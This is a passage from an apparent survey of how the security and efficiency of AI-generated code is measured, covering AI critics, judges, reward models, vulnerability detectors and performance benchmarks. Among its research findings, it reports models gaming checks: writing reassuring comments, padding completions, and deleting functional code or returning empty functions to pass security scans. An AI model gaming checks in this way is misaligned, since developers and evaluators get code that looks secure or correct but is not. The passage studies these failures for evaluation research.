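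The most useful follow-up on confidence is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 44 professional developers each did one task with Copilot and another without any AI tool. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. Copilot raised the share of working solutions on the Gmail task, which was harder, from 45% to 91%. But none of the code the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that security would count.

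Developers disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely in only 11 of 88 self-assessments, 8 without Copilot and 3 with it. That difference was not statistically significant. Developers are evidently overconfident about security even without an assistant, and it is unclear whether an assistant makes this worse.

### Giving raters a critic

If raters miss flaws, a company can try pointing the flaws out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model built at OpenAI for this purpose. It writes critiques of code for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers.

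OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded their changes, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. They could check each critique against a known bug, and they agreed with one another more often than when they ranked critiques of unaltered code.

The paper illustrates the idea with a task from Perry and colleagues, in which a program may open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT's comment warned that files in a similarly named folder (`/safedir-old`, for instance) would pass the check, and that an attacker could also exploit symlinks, files that redirect to another location. The comment gives a rater who would have approved the check at a glance a specific objection to verify.

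CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated as flawless. When it flagged a problem, they showed the critique to a contractor, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did the same to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is a little unfair because the first group contains only answers the critic had flagged. Most of the tasks also did not involve code. Still, the results suggest that some approved training data contains errors that a second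 human reading would not find.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings writes better code, because running the whole process with and without the critic was too expensive. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent biases of its own.

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they decided when it should speak up. They wanted comments that maximise this quantity:

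$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

Here *p* is the chance that a finding is correct, *S* is the trouble a true finding saves, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a true finding saves an hour, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm annoys the developer as much as losing another 20 minutes would. A comment is worth making only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. Like Cursor's 25% threshold for suggestions, the rule holds back output that is too uncertain.

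False alarms matter less during training, because no developer has to read the findings. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated checks during training put catching as many mistakes as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms. They list vulnerabilities among the dangers of AI-written code, but do not say how much weight the checks give to vulnerabilities.

OpenAI assesses whether the released reviewer works by looking at how developers respond to its comments. They change their code after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on Codex-written ones. This is useful evidence, but it depends on developers' own ability to recognise security problems. A developer who doesn't understand why a query is dangerous may ignore a correct warning.

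### AI judges and CodeFavor

Liu and colleagues gave language models the same pairs as the developers. The prompt contained the request, the two programs and the criterion, and asked for brief feedback followed by a verdict. These were the results for some of the leading models of 2024:

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
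| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2% | 79.5% | 71.3% |

People were better at judging correctness, and models at judging security. To see which program is correct, a judge may have to trace it through many steps, and the models often made false claims when they did this. Many of the security pairs depend on knowing that one function or algorithm is dangerous and another is the standard replacement, advice that appears many times in the models' training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro, like the developers, lost most of its points by declaring ties. In the pair with `os.popen`, it wrongly concluded that both versions were open to attack.

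The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that these models know the textbook cases that an analyser's rules cover, but weaker evidence that they judge well in ordinary use, where the request itself may favour the insecure program. One original request in the data asked for a SHA-1 hash, and DeepSeek V2.5, another strong model, preferred the insecure program that used one. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the requests to favour neither program, but nobody edits real users' requests this way.

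The same team also trained small, cheap judges with CodeFavor, a method that uses before-and-after pairs of programs instead of human votes. The pairs came from two sources. For the first, Llama 3 70B read changes that programmers had made to code on GitHub, discarded those without a clear benefit, and turned each of the rest into a request, a worse program, a better program and a criterion that separates them. This produced 20,641 pairs. For the second, a smaller Llama model drafted solutions to programming problems, and the 70B model criticised and revised them, which produced another 41,595 pairs.

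The training data included each pair in both orders, so that a judge could not learn to favour whichever program came first. The researchers trained one model on each of the two sources and averaged the models' weights. The finished judge takes the request, both programs and the criterion, and outputs A or B. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored 52.7% on security before this training and 92.3% after it. A version that wrote out its reasoning reached 96.6%. Judging a pair with these models cost roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as having three developers judge it.

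Like human reviewers, the judges did much better when told to consider security. When the researchers left the criterion blank, one CodeFavor judge's security accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%. Replacing the specific criterion with a general one lowered accuracy by at most three points. An AI company that asks its judge only which answer is better may therefore get less accurate security judgments than the judge can give.

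Mousavi and colleagues found something similar with Copilot. They returned to the developers' old chat sessions and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the connection could fall back on an outdated encryption standard. But it corrected only 42% of the programs that failed to verify the server's identity, and on the Gmail task it never mentioned several of the missing protections. Asking for more secure code helps only with problems the model is already able to identify and fix.

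Comments in the code also affected the judges' accuracy. When judges trained on code without comments assessed programs with them, their accuracy on correctness fell by 6 to 10%, while their accuracy on security hardly changed. Training on commented code reduced security accuracy from 91.8% to 79.2% for one of the two judges. Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more persuasive. If so, a language model trained against such a judge could learn to write reassuring comments instead of better code, much as the early Copilot model learned to pad its completions.

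### Reward models in 2026

CodePrefBench covers only one programming language, and strong models already score near the maximum on its security pairs. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) presents the broadest current test, with about 8,900 pairs in eight languages. It covers five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

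The security part has 991 pairs. Of these, 173 are reused from CodePrefBench and 769 come from GitHub changes that several language models agreed were vulnerability fixes. The reference answer again depends on software, though in the GitHub pairs a programmer wrote the fix and the project accepted it.

The researchers tested about 45 existing reward models and several of their own. Most of these models score each program separately, and they judge a pair correctly if they give the fixed program the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

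| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 50% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 75% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 78% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77% | 88% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 95% |

The two AceCodeRM models come from AceCoder, whose preference pairs are based on test results. The larger one does no better than chance on security, as the login example would lead us to expect. General-purpose reward models do better, but even the best of them, Athene, gets more than a fifth of the security pairs wrong.

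Some reward models that write out a grade scored far below 50%, and one scored only 15% on security. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of written grades. When a model gives both programs eight out of ten, the test probably counts the tie as a failure.

The Themis reward models were trained on more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering all five criteria, usually with the relevant criterion in the prompt. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat every existing model on security. To see where this ability came from, the researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on one criterion at a time. The version trained only on correctness scored 76% on security, about the same as the better general-purpose models. The version trained only on security scored 87%, and the one trained on all five criteria scored 93%. Recognising secure code thus seems to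 depend partly on recognising good code in general, but the reward model also needs examples specifically about security.

Stating the criterion in the prompt mattered less here than for CodeFavor. A version trained without criteria in its prompts still reached 92% on security, perhaps because its training data included so many security pairs.

The 95% figure may overstate how well the Themis models would perform in use, for two reasons. First, *Themis* collected much of its training data with the same method as the benchmark, although from different projects and earlier years, so its models had trained on this type of pair and the models they were compared with had not. Second, a language model trained with a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Themis* tested resistance to misleading programs for correctness but not for security, using pairs of correct and incorrect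 programs altered to fool judges. Themis-RM-32B got 81 to 83% of these pairs right, depending on the programming language, compared with 52 to 54% for Athene, the best of the existing models on security.

### Choosing a repair is easier than finding a flaw

A judge that picks the repaired program over the flawed one 99% of the time may still find far fewer than 99% of flaws when reviewing programs one at a time. The difference between the two versions shows the judge where to look. If two login pages differ only in how they build one database query, the judge only has to decide which way is safer. With a single program, the judge has to search all of the code without knowing what kind of flaw to look for or whether there is one.

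Reward models that score each program separately are also more accurate on a flawed program and its repair, because the two versions have so much in common. Suppose a flaw lowers a program's score by 1 point, and other differences between the program and its repair add random variation to the score gap, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If that variation follows a bell curve, the secure program scores higher about 98% of the time. Two answers written independently also differ in length, style and approach. If those differences raise the standard deviation to 3, the secure program scores higher only about 63% of the time, even though the flaw still lowers the score by 1 point. These numbers are invented, but online reinforcement learning involves the second kind of comparison, between newly generated answers to the same prompt.

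Scores are even less informative about a program on its own. A reward model might give a flawed program 5 and its repair 6 on one task, then 7 and 8 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no pass mark would accept both repairs and reject both flawed programs. A pass mark of 6.5, for example, would accept the second flawed program and reject the first repair. The Bradley–Terry loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair.

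The benchmarks also include a more secure program in every security pair. During training, though, a model's answers to a prompt might, for example, all contain an injection flaw. Even then, the reward model would score one of them highest, and training would make that answer more likely.

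## How vulnerabilities in generated code are detected and scored

To measure how secure a model's code is, researchers need a *detector*, a method that classifies a single program as vulnerable or not. A detector can miss a real flaw or flag safe code. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable.

### Pattern rules and static analysers

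The simplest static analysers search a program's text for patterns that often cause security problems. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built, the Insecure Code Detector. It accepts any piece of code, even a fragment that would not compile, and reports the insecure practices it finds. It has about 189 rules covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. The rules detect risky practices without checking whether an attacker could exploit them, so they also flag some harmless code.

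Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Those figures apply only to the benchmark's own tasks, which they had selected using the same detector. They ran it over open-source code and turned each flagged spot into a prompt, using either the ten preceding lines or a description written by a language model. They then used the detector again to check whether the tested model repeated an insecure practice covered by its rules. No task starts from a flaw outside those rules, and a model could produce many such flaws and still pass.

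Code fragments are also hard to analyse reliably. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the flags on CyberSecEval's 1,916 vulnerable samples, but CyberSecEval's own analyser flagged only 562. They attribute this to syntax errors and missing dependencies in the samples.

CodeQL is more sophisticated and can trace data from the point where it enters a program to the point where it could do harm, for example from a login form to a database command. CodeLMSec, another benchmark of generated code, uses CodeQL to identify vulnerable code. But CodeQL's rules can be narrow too. For example, a program that should redirect visitors only to a trusted site might check whether the site's name appears somewhere in the address. An attacker can pass this check by putting that name inside a longer address of their own. CodeQL's rule for this mistake looks for three common ways of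 writing the check in Python. Peng and colleagues show that the rule misses two slightly different versions that are just as insecure, and flags a secure one.

*PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training models to write safer code, scores the same models on CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec. It replaced CyberSecEval's detector with CodeGuru, another analyser, which its researchers considered more accurate. On CyberSecEval, OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower secure rate (64.5%) than Claude Sonnet 4 (67.9%) or DeepSeek's R1 (67.5%). On CodeLMSec, o4-mini had the highest rate of the three at 67.6%, compared with 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% for R1. The benchmarks differ in both tasks and detector, so it is unclear which difference changed the ranking.

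### Tests that attack the running program

Peng and colleagues built CWEval to judge code by running it rather than by how it looks. It has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs, and each task has two sets of tests. One set checks that the program works correctly, and the other runs it on a hostile input and checks the result. For an attack meant to make a program hang, the test sets a time limit. For memory errors in C, it compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports any access outside the memory the program is allowed to use. A test of the login page would submit `x' OR 'a'='a` as the password and check whether the login succeeded, however the programmer wrote the query.

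For every task, the researchers also wrote a secure program that passes both sets of tests and an insecure one that passes only the first. These programs confirm that the attack works and that a programmer can prevent it without losing any functionality. The task descriptions avoid words such as "safe", which might prompt the model to be careful.

An attack test can detect only the flaws it targets. A login page could withstand an injection attack and still write each password to a log file. Good tests also take a lot of work, which is why CWEval is small. *Toward Secure Code Generation* introduces a similar benchmark with 255 Python tasks, and *SECODEPLT* contains more than 5,900 samples with working attacks. Other researchers attack whole applications instead of single functions.

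### AI judges that look for one flaw

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark CoV-Eval and an AI judge, VC-Judge, that grades the code models write for it. The judge is a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on programs with known labels, including 216 that three master's students had checked for vulnerabilities. It receives a program and the name of the vulnerability type that the task tends to provoke, and decides whether the program has that vulnerability. Checking for one type is easier to do reliably, but the judge doesn't check for any other flaw.

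The researchers compared several detectors with human experts on three sets of programs: answers to the original tasks, answers to more complex tasks written by GPT-4o, and attempted repairs. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points each detector's secure rate was above or below the experts'.

| Detector | Original tasks | Complex tasks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63% (+34) | 71% (+37) | 56% (+36) |
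| CyberSecEval's detector | 59% (+40) | 73% (+26) | 58% (+38) |
| GPT-4o | 75% (−13) | 71% (−8) | 70% (+2) |
| VC-Judge | 78% (+1) | 74% (+6) | 78% (−4) |

Both static analysers rated the models as far more secure than the experts did. VC-Judge came closest to the experts overall, but the first column may overstate its agreement with them. The exact percentages in that column fit a set of 216 programs, so the judge may have been tested on its own training examples. On the complex tasks, it agreed with the experts only about one percentage point more often than CyberSecEval's detector.

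### Formal verification

A formal proof can show that a particular input triggers a flaw. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) uses a detector called COBALT, which applies pattern rules to find suspicious places in a program. COBALT then translates the suspected flaw into a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formula true.

The main example is a C program that needs memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each, so it requests *n* × 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 4,294,967,296. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the product is 4,294,967,300, which wraps round to 4, so the program requests only 4 bytes. It then tries to write more than a billion numbers into the space for one. Z3 can find such an *n* without running the program.

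Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts each and report that 55.8% of the 3,500 programs were vulnerable. Z3 proved a flaw in only 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total. The other findings come from pattern rules, like those CyberSecEval uses.

Even the proofs depend on their assumptions. On a typical 64-bit computer, C would do this multiplication in 64-bit arithmetic, and the same *n* would not wrap around. A solution to the formula also does not show that an attacker can choose *n*. However, Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked.

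Blain and Noiseux also ran CodeQL on 90 programs with proved flaws, from an earlier round with 50 prompts, and it flagged none of them. Five other tools together flagged two, but only because those programs also contained a function that one of the tools always flags. This is good evidence that these tools miss arithmetic flaws. It can't show which detector is better overall, because the sample included only flaws that COBALT had found. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT.

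### Expert review

Researchers usually judge other detectors against manual review by people who know security. The results can differ greatly. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of GitHub Copilot on the SecurityEval benchmark. CodeQL found the flaw that each task was designed to provoke in 18% of the programs, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

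Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, made a similar comparison for five detectors. They had first released the study in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. Two of the researchers read each program in a random sample, and a third settled disagreements. They describe a sample of 44, but the published results add up to 42, half of them vulnerable:

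| Detector | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (AI judge) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (AI judge) | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms, but it missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The AI judges did raise false alarms. Llama labeled every program vulnerable, so its verdicts didn't distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones. Qwen reported that one program leaked secrets through its log, although the program kept no log. Language models did far better in CodePrefBench, where they only had to choose between a flawed program and its repair.

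Experts can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Dai and colleagues give an example that CodeQL missed and that they classify as CWE-78, command injection. The prompt asked for a function that runs a given backup script, and the model's function ran the script without checking it for malicious commands. The function did what the prompt asked, and whether it is dangerous depends on who can choose the script. An expert who assumed that only the administrator could choose it might reasonably call the function safe.

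Expert review is also slow. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 380,800 programs, so they used CWEval's automatic tests and inspected only samples by hand.

### From verdicts to scores

The *secure rate* is the share of generated programs in which the chosen detector finds no vulnerability, whether or not they work. The *secure-and-correct rate* is the share that both pass the security check and work. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 70 pass the security check, 60 work and 38 do both:

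| | Works | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the security check | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Fails the security check | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The secure rate is 70%, but the secure-and-correct rate is 38%. Nearly half of the "secure" programs, 32 of the 70, do not work. They can pass because a static analyser doesn't check whether a program does its job. For example, a login function that never contacts the database contains no unsafe query for the analyser to find. A model that answered every prompt with an empty function would have a secure rate of 100% and a secure-and-correct rate of zero.

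Many researchers have measured security on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another. The two totals don't determine how many programs are both secure and correct. For example, if 70 out of 100 programs are secure and 60 are correct, anywhere from 30 to 60 could be both.

A developer will probably notice and discard a program that does not work, so the flaws in working programs matter most. In the example, 22 of the 60 working programs (37%) are vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues call this percentage the conditional vulnerability rate.

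Some scores allow the model several attempts. *func-sec@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* programs written for a task is both secure and correct, averaged over the tasks. Researchers generate *n* programs for each task, count the number *c* that are secure and correct, and calculate

$$\text{func-sec@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* include no good one. If *c* instead counts all working programs, the formula gives *func@k*, and if it counts all programs that pass the security check, it gives the secure rate at *k* samples.

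If the 100 programs above were all attempts at one task, func-sec@1 would be 38% and func-sec@10 would be 99.4%. If they came instead from a model that always succeeds on 38 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, both scores would be 38%, because extra attempts would never help. Real models fall in between. On CWEval, GPT-4o scored 50% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 71% with fifty. The higher scores reflect what the model can write, but developers benefit from them only if something picks out the secure program. When developers accept the first attempt, func-sec@1 is the relevant score.

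### Gains that came with lost function

Dai and colleagues used combined scores to re-test four techniques that other researchers had published as ways to make generated code more secure:

- SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on examples of vulnerable and secure code.
- CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each token and adds security advice to the prompt.
- PromSec scans the generated code with a tool such as Bandit, repairs it, and uses the repaired code to write a better prompt. It repeats this until the tool finds nothing.

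None of these techniques is itself preference tuning, but a preference-tuned model could get a misleading score in the same way. The researchers applied the techniques to five small open models, and also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used 2,341 Python tasks from two benchmarks, ran functional tests on every answer, and counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no vulnerabilities.

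CodeQL gave nearly every model a secure rate close to 100%, even without any of the techniques, so a technique could show almost no improvement. The other analysers gave different results. For one model tuned with SafeCoder, the secure rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. Bearer's most common finding was a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, with 200 cases. CodeQL flagged only about 14 of the 1,140 programs for any reason, so it must have passed most of those cases. Some of Bearer's alarms were probably false, since six of the fifteen checked manually were.

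PromSec's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how a security gain can disappear once function counts too:

| Score on BigCodeBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rate (Bearer) | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Secure rate (Bandit) | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Judged by either secure rate, PromSec helped. But a developer would have received fewer programs that were both secure and usable.

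The researchers also tracked individual tasks. On BigCodeBench, an average of about 21% of the programs that had worked but been insecure were later counted as secure but no longer worked. About 49% of those that had been both secure and correct also stopped working. (These are averages of the 21 individual results. The paper prints lower averages, 10% and 42%, which don't match its rows.) Some of these losses may be due to chance, because a model can fail on a second attempt at a task it solved the first time. The fall in the overall secure-and-correct rate is therefore stronger evidence than the individual losses.

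For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, the researchers read all 183 programs that had become "secure" but broken. In about 78% of them, the model had removed the code that contained the flaw. One task was to write a function that creates files in a chosen folder. With CodeGuard+, the model returned the import lines and the function's name with no code under it, and the security check passed it. A few other answers were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

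The secure-and-correct rate fell in some tests, but CodeGuard+ raised it significantly for two of the models on BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Mistral. CodeGuard+ had an unusual advantage because the researchers chose its security advice based on the flaws that the analysers had found in each model's original answer. The study also covers only Python and mostly small, older models, so its exact percentages may not apply to today's assistants.

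Peng and colleagues had found a similar problem with SafeCoder, which reduced the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked on CWEval from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both correct and secure from 14% to 7%. Among the working programs, the secure share rose only from about 45% to 48%. SafeCoder's developers saw no loss of function because they tested it on ordinary programming problems, which seldom involve security.

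*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on another set of tasks. It found that 37 to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work, and that static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. That factor is probably too high. A program met the paper's stricter standard only if two analysers, the tests and GPT-4o all approved it, so one false alarm from GPT-4o was enough to fail it.

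### When a detector exaggerates an improvement

Tuning can change which flaws a model writes, and so how many of them the detector catches. This makes comparing the model before and after tuning less reliable than it would be if detector errors stayed the same. The following invented numbers show the effect.

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are vulnerable. The detector catches 60% of the vulnerable programs and raises false alarms on 10% of the safe ones. The measured rate is

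$$0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

Now suppose that tuning lowers the true rate to 35%, but also teaches the model to write flaws that the detector tends to miss, so that it catches only 40% of the vulnerable programs. The measured rate becomes

$$0.35 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.205$$

The true rate has fallen by one eighth, from 40% to 35%, while the measured rate has fallen by about one third, from 30% to 20.5%. If tuning had changed only the kind of flaw and left the true rate at 40%, the measured rate would still have fallen, to 22%.

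Researchers can correct for known errors by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by recall minus the false-alarm rate. Before tuning, this gives (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), which is the true 40%. But if they don't know that recall dropped after tuning and apply the same correction, they get 21% instead of the true 35%. To find the new recall, they would need experts to label a fresh sample of the tuned model's programs.

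### Training and testing with the same detector

The risk is greatest when the detector used for testing also guided the training, whether by filtering the training data, labelling preference pairs or supplying a reward. Training then favours any code that detector passes, which includes secure code, code with flaws it misses, and code that does nothing. Testing with the same detector cannot distinguish between them.

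PromSec revises its prompts until a scanner such as Bandit stops finding problems. On the second benchmark that Dai and colleagues used, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral both had higher secure rates with PromSec than without it when measured with Bandit, but lower rates when measured with Bearer.

Mou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on programs that VC-Judge had labelled free of vulnerabilities. VC-Judge also graded the resulting model, whose secure rate rose by 20 points on the original CoV-Eval tasks and 17 points on the complex ones. The rate rose by only 3 points on CyberSecEval, which uses different tasks and a different detector. The change of tasks may explain part of the difference, because the training data resembled CoV-Eval. Either way, the larger gains are weak evidence of how secure the model's code would be elsewhere.

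A second detector helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Two static analysers may both miss an arithmetic flaw, for example. Attack tests and expert review are better checks on a model trained using a static analyser, because they do not rely on the same kind of rules.

### How tasks, languages and prompts change the result

Even a perfect detector would give different results on different benchmarks, because vulnerability rates vary with the type of task. The 55.8% vulnerability rate in *Broken by Default* is the average of five equal groups of prompts, with rates from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. If half the prompts had concerned cryptography and the other four groups had shared the rest equally, the same models would have averaged 44%. On CoV-Eval, GPT-4o wrote secure code for every task that invited SQL injection, but for only a third of those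 that invited command injection.

Vulnerability rates also differ by programming language. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models, and in 27 of them C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the main languages. For programs that must verify a digital signature, the rate was 73% in Go and 4% in Python. This difference is due more to the design of the Python library than to the models. The library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, so nearly every model named one.

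*Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use such different tasks and analysers that their reported gains are not comparable. Prompt wording adds further variation, though a general reminder about security makes less difference than one might expect.

Blain and Noiseux tested such a reminder on five models with 50 prompts each. They instructed the models to follow good security practice and specifically to guard against integer overflow, the wrap-round problem described above. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). The share fell by 12 points for Mistral Large and 8 for GPT-4o, but rose by 2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Code for passwords and cryptography improved slightly, but code for memory allocation hardly changed, despite the explicit warning about overflow.

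Peng and colleagues added one sentence to CWEval's prompts, asking for secure code. The share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by about 4 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 1 point for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell by 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B because fewer of its programs worked. *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real software projects, found that general security guidelines often produced code that would not compile and did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities. Measuring only the share of secure programs could have hidden the failures to work or compile.

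Blain and Noiseux also had the five models review their own programs with proved flaws, and the models labelled 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. They conclude that models can identify these flaws but fail to use that ability when they write code. That is plausible, but the test included no safe programs, so a model that labelled everything vulnerable, as Llama 3.3 70B did in Dai and colleagues' manual check, would have scored 100%.

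## Measuring efficiency and fit to the surrounding project

A program can work and resist attack but still be a poor choice because it runs much more slowly than it needs to or doesn't match how the rest of the project is written. Developers care about both efficiency and fit, so both affect which suggestion they prefer, but neither is easy to measure.

### Two correct functions, a thousandfold apart

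Suppose a shop wants to lay out *n* items in a full rectangle and needs a list of the possible widths. Both of these Python functions return the right answer:

```python
def widths_a(n):
    return [w for w in range(1, n + 1) if n % w == 0]

def widths_b(n):
    found = set()
    for w in range(1, math.isqrt(n) + 1):
        if n % w == 0:
            found.update((w, n // w))
    return sorted(found)
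```

The first tries every width from 1 to *n*. The second only has to try widths up to the square root of *n*, because widths come in pairs. For example, a million items that fit in rows of 4 also fit in rows of 250,000.

For ten items, `widths_a` checks ten widths and `widths_b` checks three, but `widths_b` does more bookkeeping. Both finish in around a microsecond, and timing them doesn't reliably show which is faster. For a million items, `widths_a` checks a million widths and `widths_b` checks a thousand, a difference that a test suite with small inputs would miss. Reading the code helps only somewhat, since the developers in CodePrefBench picked the slower program about a fifth of the time.

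A large input doesn't always require much computation. A function that checks whether a number is prime can stop at the first divisor it finds, so it finishes almost immediately on a huge even number but has to test every candidate divisor for a large prime. Running time also depends on the processor, what else the computer is doing, and which data is already in fast memory.

### How EvalPerf measures efficiency

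Liu, Xie and colleagues built the benchmark EvalPerf to deal with these problems in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024). They started from 563 short Python tasks and collected correct solutions from 21 open models. For each task, a language model wrote a program to generate demanding inputs of adjustable size. They kept doubling the input size until a correct solution took 20 seconds or ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory.

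They kept the 121 tasks on which every solution needed more than 10,000 processor instructions and the solutions fell into at least four levels of efficiency. Only 25 tasks would have qualified if they had used the hardest inputs from an existing test suite.

EvalPerf counts the instructions a program executes, which modern processors can record in hardware. The count differs by a few hundred instructions at most between runs, in programs that often execute billions. But a program executes few instructions while it waits for a disk or a database, so the count misses most of the time spent waiting. This hardly matters for short puzzles, but it would matter for a login page that sends a hundred database queries where one would do.

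Each program's score depends on how it compares with the solutions already collected:

$$\text{DPS} = \max\big(\{0\} \cup \{r_i : t_i > t^*\}\big)$$

Here *t*\* is the new program's cost, *t_i* is the cost of the slowest solution at level *i*, and *r_i* is the share of collected solutions at that level or a slower one. Suppose the four levels, from slow to fast, hold 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the solutions. A program that is faster than the slowest solution at the third level, but not the slowest at the fourth, scores 20 + 50 + 20 = 90%.

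The obvious alternative, an average speed-up, can be misleading. If model A's code is half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and a hundred times as fast on one, A comes out about 1.5 times as fast on average. EvalPerf's scores varied by at most 0.4% across two desktops, a workstation and a server.

Liu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions usually wrote more efficient code than their base models, even though the fine-tuning was not designed for efficiency. They compared each pair only on tasks both models had solved. Asking for a fast program did not consistently improve efficiency, and it often made the code less likely to work. General reminders about security had similarly mixed results.

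### Speeding up real projects

*EffiPair* (2026), which gives models feedback on where their programs spend time, still includes EvalPerf in its tests of recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5. But EvalPerf's tasks are short and self-contained. In three newer benchmarks (GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency), an agent has to make part of a real software project faster without breaking it. Each compares the agent's change with one that human programmers made. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) covers lower-level work, such as compression and programs for graphics chips.

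These benchmarks bring back the problem of timing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the human-written changes three times on each of four types of cloud machine:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human change faster in every run | Met the benchmark's own standard in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
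| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf did worst because its median human-written change altered the running time by only 0.03%, far less than the ordinary variation between runs. It times the projects' existing unit tests, which may not run the improved code much.

The scoring rule matters as well. GSO counts a task as a success only if the agent at least matches the human speed-up. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the human one to get a ratio, SR, and combines the ratios over *N* tasks with a harmonic mean:

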